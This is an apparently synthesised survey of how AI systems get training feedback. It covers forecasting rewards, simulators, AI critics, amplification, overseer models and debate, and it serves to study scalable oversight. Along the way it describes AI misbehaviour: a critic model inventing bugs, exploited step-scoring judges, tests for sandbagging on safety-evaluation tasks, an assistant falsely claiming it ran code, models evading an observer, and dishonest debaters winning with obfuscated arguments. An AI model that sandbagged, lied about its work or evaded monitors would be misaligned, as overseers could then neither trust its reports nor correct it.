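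Questions about events that have not happened yet give the cleanest test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, compares teams of professional forecasters and AI systems on such questions. The professionals led in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been due to chance. They were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026, before the release of the leading models of late 2026. Studies that claim parity with top forecasters on past events are less trustworthy, according to the synthesis, because leaks or small samples could explain their results. Open questions can also be used for training. In FutureWorld, a system covered in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a model researches an open question and receives its reward once the answer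 is known.

### What a single outcome can teach

An event with a 70 per cent chance either happens or does not, so its outcome is a very noisy label. The standard version of GRPO, the group-based update rule, can turn that noise into overconfidence because it divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the true chance is 70 per cent and a group contains two forecasts, 70 and 90 per cent, the division always gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1. The 90 per cent forecast scores better 70 per cent of the time, so its average is +0.4 and training favours it. Without the division, its larger but less frequent losses keep their full size, and its average is −0.02.

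Turtel and colleagues saw this effect. With the division, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. Without the division, though, the model also began to produce some gibberish, which the researchers reduced with extra penalties.

Training on outcomes, like training on answer keys, can reward bad reasoning. Afifi and colleagues print their trained model's forecast of whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model was supposed to forecast as of 11 June 2026, but it searched for positions from the 2024 campaign and considered what Trump would do "if elected". It gave a probability of 20 per cent. No meeting took place, so the forecast scored an excellent 0.04, which in training would have received a reward of 0.96 out of 1.

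Developers can reduce the noise by training on market prices instead of outcomes. If the market price is 70 per cent, a forecast of 90 per cent always scores worse than one of 70 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning with this method. But the model also learns the crowd's mistakes. Metaculus tuned a prompt to match its community's forecasts. The tuned prompt matched them better than the original did, but earned 2.76 points per live question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

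The outcomes of many questions also share a cause. A jump in the price of bitcoin can settle dozens of questions at once. About a third of the training questions that Afifi and colleagues used concerned cryptocurrency or finance. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to train. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, a forecast of 1 per cent adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, so training would barely correct a tenfold error. The logarithmic score penalises such errors more, but developers would still have to wait for enough disasters to occur.

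Forecasts can also change events. If a company has a 70 per cent chance of going bankrupt, an honest forecast of 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If publishing a forecast of 95 per cent frightened lenders and raised the chance to 95 per cent, the expected score would fall to about 0.05. The Brier score therefore rewards an influential forecaster for making events more predictable, whether or not anyone benefits. Outcomes also show only the result of the option somebody chose. If a developer delays a new AI system and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns what an earlier release would have done.

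### Simulators

With a simulator, developers can calculate an action's outcome without waiting for it, and can compare several actions from the same starting point. The robotics company Figure used one to train a robot to walk, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment, as Lee (2026) recounts in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The difference between simulated and real behaviour, which roboticists call the *sim-to-real gap*, is a bigger problem for hammering a nail. The simulator has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right, and if a value is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that fails in reality. Walking is easier partly because the floor does not move.

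*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used a language model to write rewards for training a four-legged robot in simulation. One reward worked in simulation but left the real robot standing still. The method added safety instructions to the request for a reward and varied physical properties such as friction during training. A robot trained on many kinds of simulated ground depends less on any one of them being exactly right.

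Some tasks are quick enough to learn on real equipment. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot for about $2,200, and it learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour. An overhead camera tracked its position $p_t$, and the reward at each step was

$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) \cdot u_t$$

which is the distance moved in the required direction $u_t$. Policies trained in the robot's simulator also worked on the real machine. The popular simulated robot that inspired the design is less realistic. It stands about 75 centimetres tall and weighs only 0.9 kilograms, which would be hard to achieve with ordinary materials. Physical robots also overheat, an effect that is difficult to simulate.

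Even an accurate simulator can give wrong feedback if its definition of success is wrong. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for physical equipment, one analysis of failed robot attempts found that in about a quarter of them, the success condition either contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction did not mention.

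### Predicting experimental results

Nobody can write an exact simulator for most research, but a language model can guess how an experiment will turn out. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such guesses as rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way other language models are built and trained. A proposal's true reward would be how much it lowers the new model's prediction error, but measuring that takes a training run of about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A typical reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 of these tests and cost more than $16 million.

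The researchers instead gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments, asked it to predict each proposal's gain, and used the predictions as the reward. Three times during training, they ran real experiments on the new proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the model's records, for a total of 200 real runs.

To test the predictor, they had it rank pairs of proposals for the same task and compared its rankings with real runs. With only the original 100 records throughout, it ranked 72 per cent of pairs correctly early in training but 37 per cent by the end, which is worse than chance. Its accuracy fell because of over-optimisation. For example, the predictor overrated one change to a training algorithm, so the model proposed similar changes more and more often, although a real run showed that the change did harm. With fresh results, the predictor's accuracy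 stayed between 61 and 69 per cent, which is far from reliable but was enough to train on.

The choice of new experiments also mattered. The table shows the actual average gain on tasks outside the training set for three ways of allocating the same 200 runs. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for models that write text one fragment at a time.

| Experiments available to the predictor | Average real gain |
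|---|---|
| 200 from the start, none added | 14.76 |
| 100 at first, then randomly chosen new proposals | 10.84 |
| 100 at first, then the highest-rated new proposals | 17.06 |

Testing the highest-rated proposals exposes overestimates that training would otherwise reinforce. The trained model also did better than GPT-6 Sol, whose proposals gained 6.51 on average, or 6.15 when it could consult 300 experimental records. Still, 39 per cent of the trained model's proposals made matters worse. Prediction error is also an unusually convenient goal, because it is a single number available as soon as a run ends.

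### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the broadest case for this kind of feedback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers are running out of useful human data, and that imitating people cannot take a model far beyond what people know. They say that having people score the model's plans does not solve this, because people judging untried plans will reject good ones that they do not appreciate. They propose that AI systems instead act in the world over long periods and receive rewards based on the consequences. A health assistant's reward might draw on a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, and a language tutor's on exam results.

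Games support the argument. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, surpassed every human player by playing millions of games against itself. But the rules of Go specify every consequence of a move, so AlphaZero could train in an exact simulation. Lee doubts that this approach will soon transform most office work, because that work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks the gap offers less protection. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that humans might have very little chance of competing with or controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. That protection depends largely on how many real attempts a system needs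 after its simulated training. The laboratory robot that learned to stop pouring early needed only three failures, which favours Christiano's view. But the robot got feedback on each pour within seconds, while a company may need a year to find out whether it hired the right person.

Another objection is that the consequences people can measure are often not the ones they care about. Beta blockers lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, so an assistant rewarded for a low heart rate might earn a high reward by recommending them. More measurements help only if somebody knows what is missing, as the hidden losses in the optical experiments showed. Measurements also cannot settle trade-offs, such as whether a lower speed limit that saves ten lives a year is worth four extra minutes on every journey.

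Silver and Sutton propose letting users influence which measurements count, and adjusting the reward when users are dissatisfied. This would catch problems that users notice, but it also makes the reward depend on human judgement again, and a user can misjudge a health plan that feels fine for years.

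## Helping human judges with critiques and smaller questions

Almost every source of feedback depends on human judgement at some point, so researchers have tried to make that judgement more accurate. An AI system can point out flaws for a person to confirm. A person can split a hard question into easier ones, or several experts can each judge only the part they know about.

### Testing helped judges against experts

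To test whether help works, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. A sandwiching experiment uses questions that the AI cannot answer reliably either. The judges answer them with the AI's help, and the researchers compare the results with specialists' answers, which the judges never see.

Anthropic's 2022 experiment used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions that test understanding of long passages. A time limit on QuALITY kept ordinary readers from studying the whole passage, which made them non-experts on it.

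The helped participants scored higher than both the assistant alone and their own unaided scores. The comparison with the assistant matters more, because participants can improve on their unaided scores just by copying. If an assistant is right 70 per cent of the time and a participant 50 per cent, the participant can gain 20 points by copying every answer. Copying is no use for oversight, where the judge is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

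### Flaws found and flaws invented

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then criticised the summaries, some with up to eight model-written critiques to draw on. Those with the critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those without. The summaries' writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted critiques and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones valid, so the help did not noticeably raise the share of bad critiques.

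The models sometimes seemed to recognize that a summary was flawed but did not produce a critique explaining why; a judge gets no help with a flaw the critique omits. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each bug and rank critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT's reward model. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about fifty minutes per task.

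CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than the reviewers did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more false ones than unaided reviewers did.

False criticism can damage training. Suppose a critic makes four comments on every correct program, and each comment has an independent 10 per cent chance of convincing the judge of a bug that does not exist. The judge would then mark down about 34 per cent of correct programs.

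CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's real training data. The researchers ran it on answers that one rater had called flawless. When people reviewed the answers it flagged, they substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better ratings led to a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

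### When help makes judges worse

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

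The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Individual accuracy was 69.3 per cent without help and 73.3 per cent for people who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. When the AI's verdict was wrong, these people did no worse than unaided people. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unaided people. Trusting an assistant too much is called *over-reliance*.

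With a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. But in a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on harder questions. They took 122 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed participants its two most likely answers, with explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, barely above the 37.7 per cent that GPT-5-mini scored alone. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions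 it had got wrong. Most of the benefit therefore came from participants adopting the model's right answers, with little sign that they had become better at catching its wrong ones.

Help with finding evidence has also worked in law. Each year, US courts review millions of default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students an assistant that cited the case documents. The largest gains came on legal requirements that called for a long search through the files, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent and reviewing time by up to 34 per cent.

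### Iterated amplification

Critiques help when a person can understand a flaw once somebody points it out. Some questions are too large for that. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transport system. The planners could build one and see how it performs, but that might take ten years. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain *iterated amplification*, which builds up a training signal from smaller questions:

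1. A person splits the question into parts, such as which design serves passengers better, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers into a decision.
3. The model trains on the original question and the decision, so that it learns to reach the decision directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now answer larger parts.

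At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the simplest questions, such as what a similar tram line cost. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to estimate what each design would cost to build. The model learns to make that estimate too, and the person can then ask it about total costs. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes four levels deep, the final answer draws on the answers to 81 of the smallest questions. To save the person's time, a separate model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

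The person also has to decide how much a faster journey is worth and which risks are acceptable. No external standard determines which design is better, so the model learns these value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model has to say where a given number ends up after, for example, 40 moves. That question splits into two questions about 20 moves each. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a program split the questions, so the experiments cannot show whether people can split real questions well enough.

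### Recursive reward modelling

In those experiments, the model learned to copy an answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead proposes *recursive reward modelling*, which rewards a model for work that a person approves of with AI help, then uses that model to help the person judge harder work. In the transport example, developers would first train an assistant on jobs that a planner can judge alone, such as estimating the cost of a single tram line. The planner would then use the assistant to evaluate complete designs from a second model. The planner's verdicts would train a reward model, which would supply the reward for the second model. Once trained, the second model could help the planner evaluate something larger, such as a transport plan for the whole region.

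The planner's checks have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks wheelchair access, training may produce designs that sacrifice it to save money. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having another model look for what the checks leave out. That would help only if the other model did not overlook the same things.

### Small errors and questions that do not split

Both methods build on answers from earlier rounds, so mistakes can accumulate. Suppose an answer is right only if all $k$ answers beneath it are right, and the errors are independent. If the smallest questions have accuracy $a_0$, the accuracy after $d$ levels is

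$$a_d = a_0^{\,k^d}$$

The table shows what happens with three parts per question and 99 per cent accuracy on the smallest ones.

| Levels of splitting | Smallest questions | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97% |
| 2 | 9 | 91% |
| 3 | 27 | 76% |
| 4 | 81 | 44% |

In the puzzle experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level. Small errors often matter less in real questions than in this formula. For example, a cost estimate that is 5 per cent out may not change which design is better.

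Repeating questions can also stop errors from growing. Suppose three copies of the model answer each question and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, a 1 per cent error rate falls to 0.03 per cent, and combining three such answers raises it to only 0.09 per cent, so errors would shrink from one level to the next. But copies of the same model often make the same mistake.

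Some questions are harder to answer correctly when they are split into parts. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average. People answered the parts the model was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions came from eight datasets, so each figure is based on only a few questions.

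Splitting did not help when the task was to tell whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. For example, GPT-5-mini split a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice, none of them about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Better instructions might fix this, but deception may be visible only in the conversation as a whole.

### Scoring each step or only the answer

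A solution to a math problem already comes in steps, so a judge can score each step instead of only the final answer. For example, a judge who reads the steps would reject a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, even though the answer is right.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in model-written solutions and trained a reward model on them. When used to choose among many attempts at each competition problem, this model picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

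Step scoring has been harder to use as a reward during training. DeepSeek tried it without success for R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. It reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to mark accurately without people. It also reported that the trained model exploited the errors of the model that scored the steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good steps, about a third of correct 20-step solutions will contain at least one rejected step.

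Someone who judges individual steps also has to recognise a good step before seeing where it leads. In a 2016 match, commentators at first thought one of AlphaGo's best moves was a mistake, and a reward based on their opinion would have discouraged it. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, one advantage of judging outcomes is that the user does not have to work out which actions produced a good result. Step scores are therefore most useful when people understand the individual steps and a wrong method can easily reach the right answer.

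### Experts who can only rule answers out

On some questions no single expert can identify the right answer, but each can judge one possibility. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

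Each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one expert at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer, and if not, they can rule out one option. Because they pick the expert at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

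Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of questions with a "no" on which the model chose the named option. When the model is right, it cannot have chosen that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and there is a $1/(K-1)$ chance that this is the one the expert named. Therefore

$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,q$$

If there are four options and a model chose the named option 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions.

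The estimate relies on experts being chosen at random. If experts could choose which option to rule out, they might name the most obviously wrong one, which the model would also avoid. If this happened on every question, $q$ would be zero and the estimated accuracy would be 100 per cent, however many mistakes the model made.

Ruling out an option also gives less information than naming the right answer. To match the precision of $n$ ordinary labels, the researchers need

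$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

labels that each rule out one option. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, that is 386 labels in place of 100. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it is 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a small model, GPT-5-nano, using questions with known answers. The table compares the estimates with the accuracy calculated from the full answer key.

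| Questions | Full answer key | Ruled-out options only |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Exams in many subjects | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 59.5% | 63.7% |

The method did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports, where a model had to choose among 16 industries. Ordinary labels gave 19 per cent accuracy, and ruled-out options gave 11 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

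The researchers generated all the experts' judgements from the answer keys, so these simulated experts never made mistakes, as real ones would. Suppose the true accuracy is 70 per cent with four options, but the expert has ruled out the right answer in 5 per cent of the "no" judgements. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's, $q$ rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and the estimated accuracy falls to 61 per cent.

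Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among automatically generated ways of organising calls to a language model, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. They tried two versions of the score and reported the better one each time, which favours the method slightly. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers and an expert for each answer. Some practical problems fit that form, such as finding which component made a large program fail, where the engineers responsible for each component may be able to rule out their own.

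### Training models to oversee other models

None of these methods gives a judge direct information about why a model behaved as it did. Two projects from 2026 train an overseer model on questions about another model's behaviour, with answers taken from experiments.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for the research organisation Transluce. The plan starts by turning a question into a program. To test for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly in a test), the program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. Running many such programs would produce training data for an overseer that predicts their results. Later training would teach the overseer to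 reason about harder cases and to turn ordinary questions into programs. People could run the programs themselves to check its findings.

Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong", because the program's output is the answer by definition. That is true of what the program measured, but the measurement may not answer the original question. For example, a model might write shorter replies when a task is labelled as a safety evaluation without trying to do badly. The model that rates the replies can also make mistakes.

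A search for sandbagging can also produce false positives by chance. If the difference in ratings varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, then about 28 in every 1,000 types of task would show a gap above 1.5 even if the label had no effect. An overseer that searched for large gaps would find these cases, so people would need to repeat the test on new tasks.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a system that already works to some extent. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, an extra role called the *observer*, which answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant. The two roles share weights, so the observer can use both the text of the assistant's reply and the computation behind it.

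The researchers built the training questions from the assistant's real behaviour. For some, they sampled five replies to a request and trained the observer to predict facts about them. For others, they secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation. In harder questions, the observer had to predict how a change to the request would alter the assistant's behaviour. The observer answered with a probability, and its reward was based on the Brier score, measured against new samples of the assistant's behaviour.

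The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on, including flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. The table gives each method's average score over five tests. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
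| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it, but the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code. Sharing weights seems to matter, because two larger models trained on the same data to judge Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model that read the conversation and reasoned about it. However, the researchers tested the observer on a single base model, and the test for cheating had only 40 examples.

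The researchers recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Developers can still use the reports to check the assistant's behaviour after training it with other feedback.

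## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An AI critic can invent flaws as well as find real ones, and a judge who cannot check its work may believe it. Debate sets a second AI system against the first and rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

### How a debate narrows a question

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. After a fixed number of turns, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater for winning.

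"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can see that the objection fails without knowing anything about either destination.

Longer debates can shrink a very large claim. Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices, and one debater says that they add up to £5 million while the other says that they do not. The judge has no time to add them up, so the debate goes as follows:

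1. The first debater states a total for each half of the invoices.
2. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £5 million.
3. The opponent picks the half whose figure is wrong, and the first debater splits that half in the same way.
4. After ten splits a single invoice is left, and the judge compares it with the first debater's figure.

If the original total was wrong, at least one of the two halves must have a wrong subtotal, and the same is true at every later split. An opponent who always picks a half with a wrong subtotal will win. If the total was right, a debater who gives true figures wins whichever half the opponent picks. In either case, the judge does ten additions and reads one invoice.

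Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal.

### What a judge could decide with optimal play

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question a debate could settle in principle. They assumed a judge who works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a single AI system gives this judge a proof, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose right answers have a short proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who both play optimally, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer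 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a debater claims that White can force a win within 20 moves. A written proof has to include an answer to everything Black might do, and if Black has ten options each time, that makes $10^{20}$ lines of play. In a debate, the first debater plays White and the opponent plays Black. The judge watches one game and checks only that the moves were legal and who won. If White really can force a win, a perfect White player will do so, and if not, a perfect Black player will prevent it. In symbols, the claim is

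$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots \forall x_n\; W(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

which means that there is a first move $x_1$ such that for every reply $x_2$ there is a further move $x_3$, and so on, that makes $W$ ("White has won") true. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten in this form, with one debater choosing the "there is" moves and the other the "for every" moves.

*Interactive proofs*, an idea from the 1980s, use a single untrusted prover and a verifier that asks it random questions. They can also settle every problem in PSPACE, but the known method turns the problem into equations and tests them at random points. Nobody can turn the question of which transport plan suits a city into such equations. The judge in a debate only has to settle the last point in dispute, which could be a question about ordinary life.

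Optimal play is a very strong assumption. Both debaters have to find the best move every time, however much computation that takes, and the judge must never get the last point wrong. In the invoice debate, the opponent needs only a calculator to find the wrong half, but perfect play in chess is far beyond any computer. Training would also have to produce debaters that play optimally.

### Obfuscated arguments

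Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. As Irving recounted in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, until one turned up that nobody could fix. The dishonest debater gave what researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one replied that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

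Prime numbers give an example. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Suppose the number has exactly one factor in a certain range, and a dishonest debater claims that there is none in the lower half and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't tell which. The debaters keep halving the range, as they did with the invoices, and the honest debater has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. The honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but most questions have no such shortcut.

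More capable debaters may still have this problem. Irving points out that even a superintelligent system would have limits, and might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it. The claim would then win by default. According to Irving, the same could happen with iterated amplification and other methods that rely on a model to explain its conclusions.

### Debates with limited computing power

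Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later introduced *doubly-efficient debate* (2023) to avoid assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. They assume instead that the debaters know a procedure for answering the question in a polynomial number of steps, some of which may rely on a person's judgement. The debaters argue about whether one of them has carried out the procedure correctly, and the judge looks at only a few of the steps. The honest debater then needs only enough computing power to run the procedure. Elasky and colleagues note in their summary of the theory that the dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more computing power.

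Fixing the procedure in advance prevents the dishonest debater from choosing a confusing argument. For the 600-digit number, the debate would be about the quick test, and the search for factors would never come up. But the theorem does not help with conclusions that a model reaches by something like intuition, without a procedure it could write out. It also treats human judgements as correct by definition. If people's judgements vary at random, the theorem also requires that small changes in the probability of each judgement have only a limited effect on the final answer.

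In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* for cases where the prover does choose the argument. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. Suppose a false argument has 100 steps and neither side can find the bad one. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is only 37 per cent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To rescue it, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is too low, but it has no good way to choose which one to challenge if it does not know which steps are sound.

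An honest argument with 100 steps could run into the same trouble. If every step is certain and the estimator gives each one 99 per cent, each estimate is off by one point, which is hard to prove, yet the conclusion falls from certain to unlikely. The theorem therefore requires a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on such small changes in the probabilities. A case that rests on ten separate pieces of evidence, any six of which would be enough, is much more stable than a chain of 100 steps, though less so if the pieces share a source. The prover must also know how to defend the true smaller claims. These conditions mean that the protocol protects the judge from many obfuscated arguments by giving up on some true conclusions with only fragile support. Irving co-wrote both papers but told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to the problem.

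### Judges with and without the evidence

Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In many experiments the researchers assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews the experiments and finds that judges do better with debate than with this kind of consultancy. Human judges made many of their mistakes with consultancy because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

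The comparison makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because a company would not normally tell its model to defend wrong answers. In *open consultancy* the model defends the answer it prefers, so a judge using debate has to do better than one who copies that answer.

Khan and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about long passages that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent with no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. But the debaters could quote the passage, which gave the judge evidence that was otherwise missing. Other experiments found much less benefit when the judge could also read the passage, which suggests that part of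 the gain came from the quotations rather than from better checking of arguments.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic questions where the judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

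Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another expects to win about ten games in eleven. They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that such a chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in their three other games: a party game about hidden killers, code with secret back doors and a war simulation. Even in debate, oversight would fail about half the time, far more often than a developer would want for a dangerous system. All the rates fell further for stronger systems.

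### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In May 2026 they reported results for five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact solution showed whether each answer was right.

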